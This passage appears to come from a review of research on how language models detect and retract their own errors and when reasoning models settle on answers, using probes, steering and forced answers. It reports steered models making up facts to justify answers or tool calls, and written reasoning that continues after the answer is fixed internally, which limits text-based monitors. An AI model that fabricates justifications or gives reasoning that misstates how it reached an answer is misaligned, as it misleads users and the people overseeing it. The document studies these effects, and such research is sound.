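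The correct reply to each of these checks was "no", so a general tendency to say "no" could have inflated the rejection rates. Rejecting 13 as a factor also doesn't establish that 9677 is prime, so GPT-4 could recognise that its justification was false without being able to recognise that its answer was wrong.

Later work found a similar gap inside written-out reasoning. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, gave 2,500 problems to two versions of Qwen3-4B, one of them a reasoning model. When a final answer was wrong, a much larger model located the faulty step and, if it contained a false fact, wrote a separate question about that fact. The original model answered this question correctly for nearly 70% of the replies with a hallucination. Some of these second attempts probably succeeded by luck, so the surrounding text may have caused fewer errors than the figure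 suggests.

In long answers, one false claim also makes the next more likely. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) divided the chance of an unsupported claim after another unsupported one by the chance after a supported one. This ratio rose from 1.08 in the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters) to 1.71 in the 8-billion version. Over the same range, the chance of an unsupported claim after a supported one fell from 74% to 29%. The larger model made fewer errors, but they came more often in runs. Runs could also arise because some parts of a topic are harder than others. Chakrabarti controlled for this only partly, by checking that the pattern held in answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims.

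An intervention gives better evidence that earlier text affects later errors. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to flag doubtful claims by Gemma 3 12B, and trained the model to retract or correct them. Hallucinations fell by 58%, and 35 percentage points of that came from inserting the corrections into the answer while the model was still writing it. But the inserted corrections may have made the model more cautious in general, since factual claims per answer fell from about 64 to 59.

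### Answering, checking and answering again

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* measures detection and correction separately. Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 TriviaQA questions and rated its confidence. A second prompt showed it each answer and asked whether the answer was correct, Y or N. A third prompt showed it the question, the answer and the verdict, and asked what it believed the correct answer was. Gemma always wrote its most probable token, so random sampling could not explain a better second answer. Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%, a net gain of about 270 right answers.

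Gemma endorsed 98% of its right answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones. Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell the two apart (d′) from a general leaning towards one reply (c). If z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, the rounded rates give

d′ = z(0.98) − z(0.68) = 2.05 − 0.47 = 1.58

c = −[z(0.98) + z(0.68)] / 2 = −1.26

Gemma's d′ was 1.67 and its c was −1.34, calculated from the unrounded data. A d′ of 0 would mean it could not tell right answers from wrong ones, and a c of 0 would mean it had no bias toward "yes" or "no". So Gemma could distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones to a useful degree, but it said "yes" so readily that it accepted most of its wrong answers.

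For a subset of 1,929 questions, the researchers also showed Gemma wrong answers that another model had invented. Gemma endorsed 31% of the plausible ones and 2% of the absurd ones, compared with 59% of its own errors on the same questions. This difference could arise without Gemma favouring its own answers, because its errors are the wrong answers it found most probable. It had also answered most of these questions correctly the first time, which made the invented answers easy to reject.

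Of 1,764 wrong answers, Gemma rejected 540 and changed 528 of those. It also changed 328 that it had just endorsed. Only about a third of these 856 replacements were right, and the share was about the same whether Gemma had rejected or endorsed the original answer.

The researchers then trained probes on the hidden state at the post-answer token, where earlier experiments had found a stored confidence signal. They compared the probes with the best combination of behavioural measures, such as verbal confidence and log-probability confidence.

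| What the score predicts | Behavioural measures | Post-answer probe |
|---|---|---|
| Y or N, all answers | 0.908 | 0.986 |
| Y or N, wrong answers only | 0.715 | 0.958 |
| Whether Gemma changes a wrong answer | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Whether the replacement is right | 0.475 | 0.614 |

The first two rows are AUROCs for predicting Gemma's verdict. The 0.986 means that the hidden state predicts the verdict almost perfectly before the request for one appears in the prompt. It doesn't measure how well the probe detects errors, because the verdict is often mistaken. Restoring this state also has a causal effect. When the researchers hid the answer from the model, d′ fell from 1.17 to 0.09, and restoring the post-answer state at layer 30 raised it to 0.89. Removing that state alone had no effect, because the last answer token holds much of the same information.

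The researchers conclude from the last row that the model has information about whether it can fix an error, but an AUROC of 0.614 supports only a weak version of this claim. The result for Qwen 2.5 7B was similar (0.679, against 0.575 for behavioural measures). On a second task, labelling how one sentence relates to another, the AUROC was 0.862. But the probe trained on trivia reached only 0.547 on that task, so there is little evidence of a general signal that an error is fixable.

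How much room a model has to reason also affects how well it corrects its answers. In *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026), a user objected to multiple-choice answers without giving a reason. With up to 1,024 tokens for its reply, Qwen3-4B corrected 43% of its wrong answers, and accuracy rose by 5.7 points. With at most 96 tokens, accuracy stayed level or fell slightly.

### When nobody asks

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, compared prompted and unprompted correction by inserting the same error either into the user's message or into the model's own unfinished reply. The measure is

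blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

If a model recovers from 80% of the errors in a user's message but only 20% of those in its own reply, its blind spot is 75%. The average blind spot across 14 models without reasoning training was 64.5%.

These inserted errors include some that no competent model would make, such as 1 + 1 = 3. Tsui also tested errors that models had made naturally and left uncorrected. When a user presented the same errors, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Models often miss false statements from other sources too. In *PHRBench* (2026), false background information in the prompt lowered the accuracy of 18 models by an average of 7.7 points compared with true information, and successful corrections were rare.

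*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (Yang and Jia, 2025) studies retraction in cases where models have the knowledge to recognise their errors. Yang and Jia asked models for a person with a given profession and birthplace, such as a politician born in New York City, or for a child of a named celebrity. If a model answered "Hillary Clinton" to the politician question, they asked it separately where she was born. They kept a wrong answer only if the model's replies to such checks contradicted the requirements of the original question. They also kept right answers that the model could confirm. They then put each question and answer back into a prompt and let the model continue writing.

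Retraction recall is the share of wrong answers that a model takes back. It ranged from 1.5% to 26% across three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Of the answers that were taken back, 77% to 99% were wrong.

The 26% ceiling depends on the model and the prompt. Llama 3.1 70B retracted 53% of its wrong answers to the birthplace questions. The 8B version retracted 46% instead of 26% when the question began with "Can you name", and 6% when the prompt ended with "Just name one". An instruction to be brief discourages the model from adding a sentence to retract its answer.

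### Momentary belief

The models could recognise these answers as wrong, so Yang and Jia tested whether the models' hidden states reflected the error when they gave the answer. They trained probes on right and wrong answers to other trivia questions, then applied them just after the model's own answers. The probes were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones but much better at predicting which answers the model would retract. Yang and Jia call what the probes detect the model's momentary belief. On this account, Llama can correctly say where Clinton was born, yet be in a state that usually follows a right answer just after wrongly naming her.

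The probes may measure something broader than belief. GPT-4 made up the wrong answers in the training data, so the probes could have learned how plausible an answer seems, and Clinton is a plausible New York politician. Ordinary uncertainty is an unlikely explanation, because two measures of it predicted retraction barely better than chance (an AUROC of 0.5). The entropy of the answer's tokens had an AUROC of 0.52, and disagreement among five sampled answers had 0.53.

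Yang and Jia then steered each model at the last answer token only, along the difference between its average states for right and wrong trivia answers. The table gives the share of wrong answers that each model retracted.

| Model and questions | No steering | Towards "wrong" | Towards "right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, birthplace | 26% | 93% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, celebrity | 15% | 77% | 3% |
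| Qwen 2.5 7B, birthplace | 11% | 84% | 1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, celebrity | 3% | 70% | 1% |
| OLMo 2 7B, birthplace | 13% | 76% | 0% |
| OLMo 2 7B, celebrity | 2% | 74% | 0% |

Steering therefore has a strong effect on retraction, but it doesn't make the model better at judging which answers to take back. On the birthplace questions, where right and wrong answers were about equally common, roughly half of the answers that the steered models took back were right. The direction also had some effect on maths. Yang and Jia applied steering near the first error in each of 188 wrong solutions by Llama. Steering towards "wrong" led to the right final answer in 38% of cases, compared with 18% for steering the opposite way, so some of the gain probably came from simply disturbing the model.

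### Two routes to a retraction

The first route is to keep writing. Without steering, Llama ended its sentence or its reply right after the answer in 74% of the birthplace examples. Steering towards "wrong" cut this to 0.2%, and the model went on to mention details such as the person's birthplace, which could then conflict with the question. Yang and Jia produced part of this effect without steering by adding "is" after the name. This raised Llama's recall from 26% to 57% on the birthplace questions but didn't improve it on the celebrity questions.

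Stopping early can't explain low recall in every model. Qwen stopped directly after the answer in only 0.3% of the birthplace examples, but it retracted only 11% of its wrong answers.

The second route is through attention to the answer. Attention weights determine how much information a token takes from each earlier position, and value vectors determine what that information is. Steering towards "wrong" changed both. To compare their effects, Yang and Jia copied one or the other from a steered run into an unsteered one, with "is" already in place. On the birthplace questions, copying the weights raised Llama's recall only from 57% to 59%, while copying the value vectors raised it to 98%, about as high as full steering. On the celebrity questions, copying the value vectors raised recall from 14% to 56%, compared with 82% for full steering. Steering therefore makes the model attend slightly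 more to the name it gave, but most of the effect comes from a change in the information it takes from that name.

Yang and Jia also fine-tuned Llama to follow each answer with "is the correct answer" or "is not the correct answer". On new questions of the same kinds, recall rose to 85% for birthplaces and 90% for celebrities. The steering vectors from the original model still controlled the fine-tuned model, and the original probes tracked correctness better than before. Yang and Jia take this to mean that training made the momentary belief more accurate and preserved its link to retraction. The training supplied correctness labels for closely related questions, so it may not help much with other subjects.

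The original hidden states probably already contained some of the missing information. A separate probe, trained on right and wrong answers to these questions, distinguished them with 82% accuracy. When Yang and Jia used the probe to choose which way to steer for each answer, recall rose to 74% without fine-tuning, and 81% of the retractions were justified. However, they had added some right answers from the answer key, so the probe may partly have distinguished supplied answers from ones the model wrote.

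### Had the model decided when it answered?

When a model writes "Hillary Clinton" and then takes it back, the retraction may be its first judgment of whether the name is right. To check the name against a birthplace, the model has to recall where that person was born, which is much easier once the name is in the text. The celebrity questions depend on the same asymmetry, because models can often name a star's parent but fail to name the star when given the parent. In such cases, the model may be able to check an answer only after writing it.

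Alternatively, the model may have already accepted the name and later reversed itself. The weak link between retraction and uncertainty is some evidence against the related idea that models mostly retract answers they hesitated over while choosing. Steering at the last answer token shows that the model's state once the name is complete can determine whether it retracts the answer. Neither result rules out an earlier judgment. A more direct test would apply the belief probe at the last prompt token and check whether it already predicts the retraction.

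The absence of a retraction is no better evidence of a decision. Adding "is" more than doubled Llama's recall on the birthplace questions, which means the model would have taken back many of its unretracted answers if it had written a little more. Those replies ended before the model had committed to its answer.

### Models that reason before answering

Yang and Jia leave out reasoning models, which often write "Wait, no" and try another answer. Tsui found that these models have a small blind spot or none. Qwen3-14B, which can run with or without reasoning, reached the right answer after an inserted error 12% of the time without reasoning and 84% with it. Adding the word "Wait" after the error raised the rate without reasoning to 87%, which suggests that reasoning models differ from other models more in habit than in knowledge.

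Training data could explain the habit. In the ordinary fine-tuning sets that Tsui examined, the typical example contained no words such as "Wait" or "However". The typical example contained 30 such words in one large set written by reasoning models and 170 in another. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of the reasoning-model sets reduced its blind spot by 76%.

A reversal in a chain of thought is also weaker evidence of a changed decision than a retraction after an answer, because the model may only have been considering the name it drops. Frequent backtracking does not guarantee that a model recovers from an error, either. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025), inserting an error into the first reasoning step substantially reduced accuracy. In *TuringSpace* (2026), which tests models on interactive visual puzzles, some models reached a correct solution in their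 reasoning and then returned to their original misreading of the screen.

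## When a reasoning model settles on its answer

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before its answer, but much of that text may come too late to change the answer. Settling on an answer is different from judging that it is right, since a model can be as settled on a wrong answer (Hopfield) as on the right one (Sugeno).

### Three ways to time it

One way to find when a model settles on its answer is to train a probe to predict the final answer from the hidden states so far, and see when it starts predicting correctly. Another is to cut the reasoning short at different points, make the model answer immediately, and see when that answer matches the final one. A third is to measure the probability of the final answer at many such cuts and see when it stops changing.

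These measures can give different times for the same reasoning. Here is an invented ten-step trace for the question about the 2010 award. The trace ends with the answer Sugeno.

| Step | What the model writes | Probe's probability for Sugeno | Forced answer | Probability of Sugeno when forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing yet | 0.45 | Hopfield | 0.20 |
| 1 | The award covers fuzzy systems | 0.55 | Hopfield | 0.25 |
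| 2 | Hopfield is a candidate | 0.62 | Hopfield | 0.15 |
| 3 | Sugeno is another | 0.80 | Sugeno | 0.50 |
| 4 | Hopfield is more famous | 0.75 | Hopfield | 0.30 |
| 5 | Hopfield's year was 2009 | 0.90 | Sugeno | 0.70 |
| 6 | Sugeno worked on fuzzy systems | 0.93 | Sugeno | 0.85 |
| 7 | So it was Sugeno | 0.96 | Sugeno | 0.96 |
| 8–10 | Rechecks the dates | 0.97 | Sugeno | 0.97 |

The probe's top answer is Sugeno from step 1 onwards. The forced answer changes to Sugeno at step 3, goes back to Hopfield, and then stays Sugeno from step 5. The probability comes within 0.05 of its final value at step 7. A researcher could therefore report that the model settled 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the way through, depending on the measure used.

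The probe can predict the final answer before the model would give it because the probe learns from finished traces. It may learn that a certain early state usually leads to "Sugeno" even though the model would still output "Hopfield" if stopped there. The probe may also detect words that the model is about to write, which is a separate objection to treating probe results as evidence of decisions.

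In real data too, there is a large gap between when a model first gives the right answer and when its answer stays right. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, cut short the written working of three versions of Olmo-3-7B on four- and six-digit sums and made them answer. The models could often give the right total before any working, but their accuracy fell sharply after the first few steps and recovered only near the end. Halfway through, at most 18.8% of traces had reached a point after which every forced answer was right.

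The models may only appear to lose the total and find it again, because partway through a sum the most likely thing to write next may be a partial result, such as the digit for one column. Dalton also counts only right answers, so a model that had settled on a wrong total would appear never to have settled.

### Answers that exist before the reasoning

A model's answer can sometimes be predicted before it has written any reasoning. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) asked five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models, which had no special training in reasoning, to think step by step through yes-or-no tasks. They used a difference-of-means probe to predict each final answer from the model's activations at the last token before the reasoning began. The probe's AUROC was at least 0.988 in every model when the task was to spot anachronisms or judge whether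 a social interaction was acceptable, but between 0.688 and 0.878 when the task was to decide whether a conclusion followed from some premises.

That pattern makes sense, because written reasoning also helped most on the logic task. It raised the 9-billion-parameter Gemma's accuracy from 65% to 90% on logic, but only from 87% to 88% on anachronisms.

But an answer that is readable this early can still change. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. When they instead replaced it with reasoning that contained a mistake implying the opposite answer, every model changed its answer on more than half of the anachronism questions, even though the models didn't need the reasoning to answer them.

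Steering along the probe's direction also often flipped answers, and the models sometimes made up facts to support the new answer. One wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. However, the researchers added the vector at every token after the prompt, including the answer tokens, so the flips may come partly from the vector's direct effect on the answer. Steering had little success on the one reasoning model they tried.

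### Recall questions and hard science questions

Two much larger reasoning models show a similar difference between tasks. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS 120B. They used MMLU-Redux, a cleaned-up version of MMLU that mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Every question has four options.

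A linear probe on a single token did badly because no one token in a long trace reliably encodes the answer. Goodfire, where most of the researchers work, reports in its summary *Reasoning Theater* that the best such probe was 31.85% accurate, compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers instead used an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each hidden state so far and combines them. It predicted the model's final option 87.98% of the time, averaged over all positions in the MMLU traces.

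They compared this probe and forced answers with a monitor, a separate language model that read only the text so far. The monitor had to name the option the reasoning had indicated, or reply "N/A" if it had not indicated one. On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, and the monitor caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started near chance and improved gradually.

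Boppana and colleagues measured this difference by comparing how fast the probe and the monitor improved over the trace. A monitor that starts far behind the probe and catches up has a much steeper slope. For R1, the average gap between the slopes was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so the claim that reasoning matches internal state more closely on hard questions holds much better for R1.

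The researchers call reasoning "performative" when the model keeps deliberating in writing after its answer has become readable. The label is a bit harsh, though Goodfire adds that it doesn't imply deception. The monitor was bound to start low because it could defer until the text indicated an answer. The gap shows that the model had not yet stated an answer, which is a milder fault than giving a false account of how it reached one.

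On an MMLU question about what people meant by the term "New World Order", the probe gave one option a probability of over 90% before R1 had written any reasoning. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and it went through all four options three times. On a question about printing an item from a list-like object in Python 3, the probe first predicted the answer that would be right in Python 2. Its prediction changed at about the time R1 identified the difference between the versions, at step 38.

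Such changes of direction, which include backtracking and sudden realisations, made up 2.0% of steps in R1's MMLU traces where the probe was highly confident throughout, and 4.5% in the others. This suggests that "wait" often accompanies real uncertainty. But the 2.0% rate means that the model also sometimes reconsiders in writing while the answer the probe reads stays the same.

The timing is much less clear. For R1 on MMLU, reconsiderations were twice as common in the ten steps after a large shift in the probe's prediction as at other times. GPQA-Diamond showed no such pattern, and in GPT-OSS the written change tended to come before the shift. The results also depended on the size of the window. A model that writes "wait" therefore may not have just changed its answer, and the Python example is neater than most cases.

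On MMLU, the probe could read the answers of larger models in the R1 family earlier in their reasoning. For the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy started near chance and rose sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. Some models may simply recall the answer to a question that others have to work out.

If the rest of the reasoning can't improve the answer, there is little reason to generate it. Stopping R1 once the probe reached 95% confidence saved 68% of tokens on MMLU and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, it saved 33% with no loss of accuracy. For GPT-OSS, it saved 61% on MMLU and 26% on GPQA-Diamond, keeping 95% and 98% of the accuracy. These tests used the probe's prediction as the answer, so this version works only when the possible answers are fixed in advance.

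### The commitment boundary

Scalena and colleagues looked for the single sentence that does most to settle the answer. They used gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and a Gemma 4 model with 26 billion parameters on competition maths, logic puzzles and GPQA-Diamond. They forced an answer after each sentence and recorded the probability p(i) of the most likely answer token. The effect of sentence i is

Δ(i) = p(i) − p(i−1)

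and the commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest Δ. Suppose the probability is 0.10 with no reasoning and then 0.12, 0.15, 0.85 and 0.88 after the first four sentences. The effects are 0.02, 0.03, 0.70 and 0.03, so the boundary is the third sentence.

In gpt-oss-20b, the answer usually arrived in one jump. Over 3,119 traces, the largest effect was typically 4.6 times the second largest, and most readings were close either to the level with no reasoning or to the level with all of it.

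Scalena and colleagues kept only traces where the model was wrong without reasoning and where reasoning raised its confidence in the right answer by at least 0.5. This guarantees a large total rise in each trace, but not that a single sentence produces most of it. The selection also removes many of the easy recall questions, where answers are readable earliest.

The formula tracks confidence in whichever answer is on top, so a jump towards a wrong guess can count as the boundary. If confidence goes from 0.10 to 0.60 for Hopfield and then to 0.90 for Sugeno, the largest rise is the one towards Hopfield. This seems to have caused little trouble in practice. In a check on problems from AIME, a maths competition, the text up to the boundary was enough to reproduce the final answer in every retained trace.

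The models differed greatly in how much of their reasoning came after the boundary. Gemma usually reached it after 13% to 23% of its reasoning tokens, so it wrote roughly four-fifths of its reasoning after settling on an answer. The gpt-oss-20b model usually reached it after 43% to 68%, and much of what it wrote afterward was hedging and rechecking.

To test whether this later text matters, the researchers changed numbers in gpt-oss-20b's AIME traces by up to 5 in either direction. They either cut the trace at the boundary and changed numbers in the remaining text, or kept the whole trace and changed only numbers after the boundary.

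| Numbers altered | Same answer after changes before the boundary | Same answer after changes past the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

In the bottom row, damage to the later text changed 28% of answers even though all the earlier reasoning was intact. Scalena and colleagues therefore go too far in calling the later text epiphenomenal, meaning that it accompanies the answer without affecting it. A fairer conclusion is that the later text is usually unnecessary but can still do harm. It may also have uses that forcing an answer wouldn't reveal, such as preparing the model for a follow-up question.

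Before the boundary, the model made mid-guesses in many traces and later dropped them. These traces averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for traces that went straight to the final answer. Separate runs on the same problem also tended to produce the same mid-guesses. The model's early reasoning therefore seems to involve a real choice between candidates, even when its later reasoning doesn't.

The researchers trained attention probes to detect the final stage while the model was still writing. On the maths set used for training, stopping after five positive predictions in a row saved 26% of tokens and kept 98% of full accuracy. On logic puzzles, accuracy fell from 97% to 86% and the saving was only 6%, so stopping on the probes' predictions is risky in unfamiliar tasks.

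### Being settled and being right

None of these measures requires the answer to be right. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but the model recommended walking in 85% to 100% of sampled runs under every prompt, even with room for 4,096 tokens. A second language model, trained to answer questions about hidden states, read "walk" from Qwen3-8B's hidden states shortly before the recommendation in 10 of 16 runs that ended with walking and 5 of 6 that ended with driving. With so few runs, this is only a hint, but it fits the idea that the model has a default answer that longer reasoning occasionally overturns.

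Reasoning can also lead an undecided model to settle on the wrong answer. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) examined errors on multiple-choice questions about images. Before any reasoning, the right option was slightly ahead on average. A quarter of the way through the reasoning, the wrong option was ahead, and it stayed ahead to the end.

A probe for correctness instead predicts whether the model's current answer is right. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, split reasoning into stretches that each ended in an intermediate answer, marked each answer right or wrong, and trained a probe on the hidden state at the end of each stretch. A trace that considered Hopfield and then Sugeno would supply one wrong example and one right one. For a version of Llama 8B trained on R1's reasoning, the AUROC was 0.84 on competition maths and 0.67 on logic questions.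 A probe trained on the logic questions reached only 0.74 on the maths.

The signal was present before the intermediate answer and grew stronger as the answer approached. On the maths problems, probe accuracy was 65% a tenth of the way through a stretch, 69% halfway, 74% near the end and 79% at its peak. But about 77% of the intermediate answers in this dataset were right, so a probe that always predicted "right" would be about as accurate as the best one. AUROC, which doesn't depend on the share of right answers, also rose towards the answer.

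Zhang and colleagues then stopped the reasoning at the first intermediate answer that the probe rated above 0.85. This used 24% fewer tokens and lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 88.2%. With a threshold of 0.9, the saving was 19% and accuracy stayed at 88.6%. The model had evidently kept reasoning after reaching answers that its hidden states indicated were very likely right. That may be wasteful, but it isn't irrational if extra checking carries no penalty and might catch an error.

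Whether a model will solve a problem can be predicted better than chance before it starts writing out its reasoning. In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Matthes and colleagues (2025) used a probe to predict, from Llama 3.1 8B's hidden states at the end of the prompt, whether it would solve a maths problem by writing out its reasoning. They balanced the data so that guessing would be right half the time. On olympiad problems, the probe was right 76.4% of the time, compared with 69.1% for a classifier that read only the text. Using the hidden states at the end of the reasoning instead gave 75.9%, which was no improvement. Without written reasoning, the model solved only about 18% of these problems, so its hidden states carried some information about whether it would succeed well before it could usually have produced the answer.

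A model can thus predict that it will succeed before it has an answer, and it can settle on an answer without good grounds. An answer that stops changing early in the reasoning trace is poor evidence that the model knows it, and a trace that changes direction often may still end in a well-founded answer.

### Choosing to call a tool

Many reasoning models can call a tool, such as a search engine or a weather service. Deciding whether to call one resembles abstention more than choosing between two names does, because the model must decide what kind of reply to give. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (*Therefore I am. I Think*, 2026) tested whether this decision is readable before the reasoning starts. They used Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B on two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL.

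A linear probe on the model's state before the first reasoning token predicted whether the model would call a tool. Its AUROC was above 0.90 in all four combinations and above 0.95 in three. The probe's performance dipped about 5% of the way into the reasoning, then recovered. The early prediction matched the prediction at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time, so the reasoning may still change a fair number of choices.

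The researchers then steered the models towards or away from calling a tool, using the difference between the average early states in the two cases. They report that the steering flipped 7% to 79% of choices, depending on the model and benchmark. The table gives the rates at the strongest setting, with 100 examples in each cell.

| Model and benchmark | Stopped calling a tool | Started calling a tool |
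|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

A vector from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped nothing, so the effect is specific to this direction. But the vector that did cause flips, though taken from the state before the reasoning, was applied to the prompt and every later token. As with the yes-or-no answers, the flips therefore show that the direction affects the outcome, but not that the early state alone determined it.

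In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, the model replied that it could not play the song. With steering, it reasoned that the user might want the volume tool after all and set the volume to 100. In 53 of the 58 When2Call cases where steering made Qwen call a tool and two judge models agreed on what had changed, Qwen made up facts, values or intentions to justify the call.

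Calling for help and admitting ignorance both make sense when the model can't give a good answer by itself. In the threshold experiment of Kumaran and colleagues, the model abstained by asking an all-knowing model for help. But the same lack of knowledge can call for either choice, depending on the model's tools. A model that doesn't know who won the award should search if it has a search engine, and otherwise say that it doesn't know.

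The probe's labels also don't separate knowing from not knowing. In When2Call, about 57% of the examples call for a tool, 12% for a direct answer, 14% for a request for missing information and 17% for an admission that the available tools can't help. The probe puts everything except a tool call into one class, so a confident direct answer counts the same as "I can't do that". The model can also tell from the prompt whether a tool fits the request, without estimating what it knows. Early tool choices therefore show that the model is leaning towards a kind of reply, but they are little evidence that it has judged what it knows.

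### What the timing depends on

Researchers disagree about whether the task or the model matters more. Scalena and colleagues found that the position of the boundary depended mainly on the model family. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, found that the task mattered more across nine models and seven benchmarks. At each step, they checked whether the hidden states already gave the right answer a probability above 0.3, and whether the text had stated it. The two matched on 61.9% of steps on average. Differences between their four main models were too small to detect, while differences between benchmarks were large. For Llama 3.1 8B, the two matched on 91% of steps in one set of logic problems and 28% in a planning task.

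The two studies measure different things, which probably explains much of the conflict. Agreement between the hidden states and the text can be low because the answer forms early or because the model is slow to write it down. Scalena and colleagues measure only where the answer forms. They also removed the questions that need no reasoning, so their comparison leaves out much of the variation in difficulty.

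Models seem to settle even later on problems with many valid solutions. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) cut the reasoning at each tenth of its length and let the model continue freely 16 times from each cut instead of forcing an answer. The share of continuations that reached the original solution grew over much of the reasoning, with a jump when the model first tried specific values. Nothing in such a problem singles out one solution in advance, so the model's first attempt strongly influences which solution it reaches.

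The award question is at the other extreme because it asks for a single fact, with little to work out. A name would probably be readable in a large reasoning model before it wrote any reasoning, and that name could as easily be Hopfield as Sugeno. On a hard science problem, the same model would more often have to work towards its answer.

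## Whether a readable answer shows that a decision has been made

On the award question, a probe might read "Hopfield" from a reasoning model's hidden states before the model has written any reasoning. Concluding that the model has already decided on Hopfield takes four premises:

1. At time t, a probe predicts the model's answer from its hidden states.
2. The prediction does not come merely from the question's text, the reasoning written so far or the word the model is about to write.
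3. The model uses the information that the probe reads.
4. Nothing the model computes after t overturns that information.

If all four conditions hold, it is fair to say that the model had decided by t. Each condition needs different evidence. Accuracy on new questions can show that the prediction works. Ruling out other sources requires comparing the prediction with those of other predictors, such as a classifier that sees only the text. Testing whether the model uses the information requires changing it and observing the effect. Testing whether the answer lasts requires checking later points in the same reply.

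### Checking that the probe has found something

A probe can score well through its own learning capacity, because one with enough parameters can memorise its training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check on this. They train the same kind of probe on a control task with random labels, which the probe can learn only by itself, since the hidden states contain nothing that corresponds to them. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the resulting measure as

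selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe with 90% accuracy on the real task and 85% on the control has a selectivity of only 5 points, so its accuracy on the real task is weak evidence about the model. Hewitt and Liang found that, in part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy.

### The final answer or the next word

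When a model weighs several candidates by name, its hidden state just before it writes "Hopfield" has to favour that name, even if the model goes on to choose Sugeno. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) separates the signal for the next name from the signal for the final answer, using a method called emission-controlled probing. The same kind of probe is trained twice at one position, once to predict the candidate that the model will name next and once to predict its final answer.

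Their main test uses DecisionDepth, a set of synthetic puzzles in which every candidate appears once and in the same role, so surface cues don't reveal the answer. The researchers had Qwen3.5-4B write out its reasoning and kept the traces that ended with the right answer. They read the hidden state just before the model first named a wrong candidate, if it had not yet named the right one.

The two predictions have different chance levels. With K candidates, a random guess at the final answer is right 1/K of the time. The next candidate is always a wrong one here, so a probe that had learned only to avoid the right answer would score 1/(K − 1). The researchers therefore compare

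gap = (accuracy on next candidate − chance) − (accuracy on final answer − chance)

| Model and task | Next candidate (chance) | Final answer (chance) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, DecisionDepth | 0.966 (0.234) | 0.221 (0.186) | 0.696 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, DecisionDepth | 0.867 (0.244) | 0.240 (0.192) | 0.575 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, logical deduction | 0.705 (0.211) | 0.166 (0.173) | 0.511 |

The bottom row is weaker evidence, because some of its positions come after the model has already named the right answer.

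On DecisionDepth, Qwen's final answer became readable only when the model was about to write it. The probe's accuracy rose from 0.182 at sixteen tokens before the answer's first mention in the conclusion to 0.393 at four tokens before and 0.857 at one token before. Two tokens after the mention, it had fallen to 0.389.

A low score can also mean that the probe is too weak. To test this, Han and colleagues added a vector for the right answer to the hidden states and retrained the probe. Its accuracy on the final answer rose to 0.975 with the vector at full strength, 0.317 at a tenth of that strength and 0.249 at a thirtieth, all above the 0.221 without the vector. The probe can therefore detect an answer in that form, though the model might encode its answer in some other way.

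They also shuffled the labels for the next candidate before training, which should bring accuracy down to chance. It did for Qwen on DecisionDepth. In a separate test on a reasoning model, accuracy stayed at 0.426, above the chance level of 0.333, because models tend to discuss options in order and a probe can learn that order. The researchers don't count that test as evidence.

In DecisionDepth, the final-answer probe scored close to chance before a wrong candidate, so the result doesn't show that it mistook a passing candidate for a decision. The near-chance score may well be correct, because Llama did no better than guessing on these puzzles without written reasoning and probably had no answer yet. The probe could lead to that mistake where the next name and the final answer are the same, since a high score there could come from either signal.

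### A case where the final answer is easier to read

The order reversed when Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions with its reasoning mode on. They used an attention probe this time and tested it wherever the next option letter differed from the final one. At layer 22, the probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 0.628, while the probe for the next letter beat its own by 0.230.

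Recent text can't easily explain this, because the final-answer probe was already 0.402 above its baseline before the model had mentioned any option. On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe gave the model's answer 80% of the time and the correct one 12%, so it was predicting the model's answer rather than the correct one.

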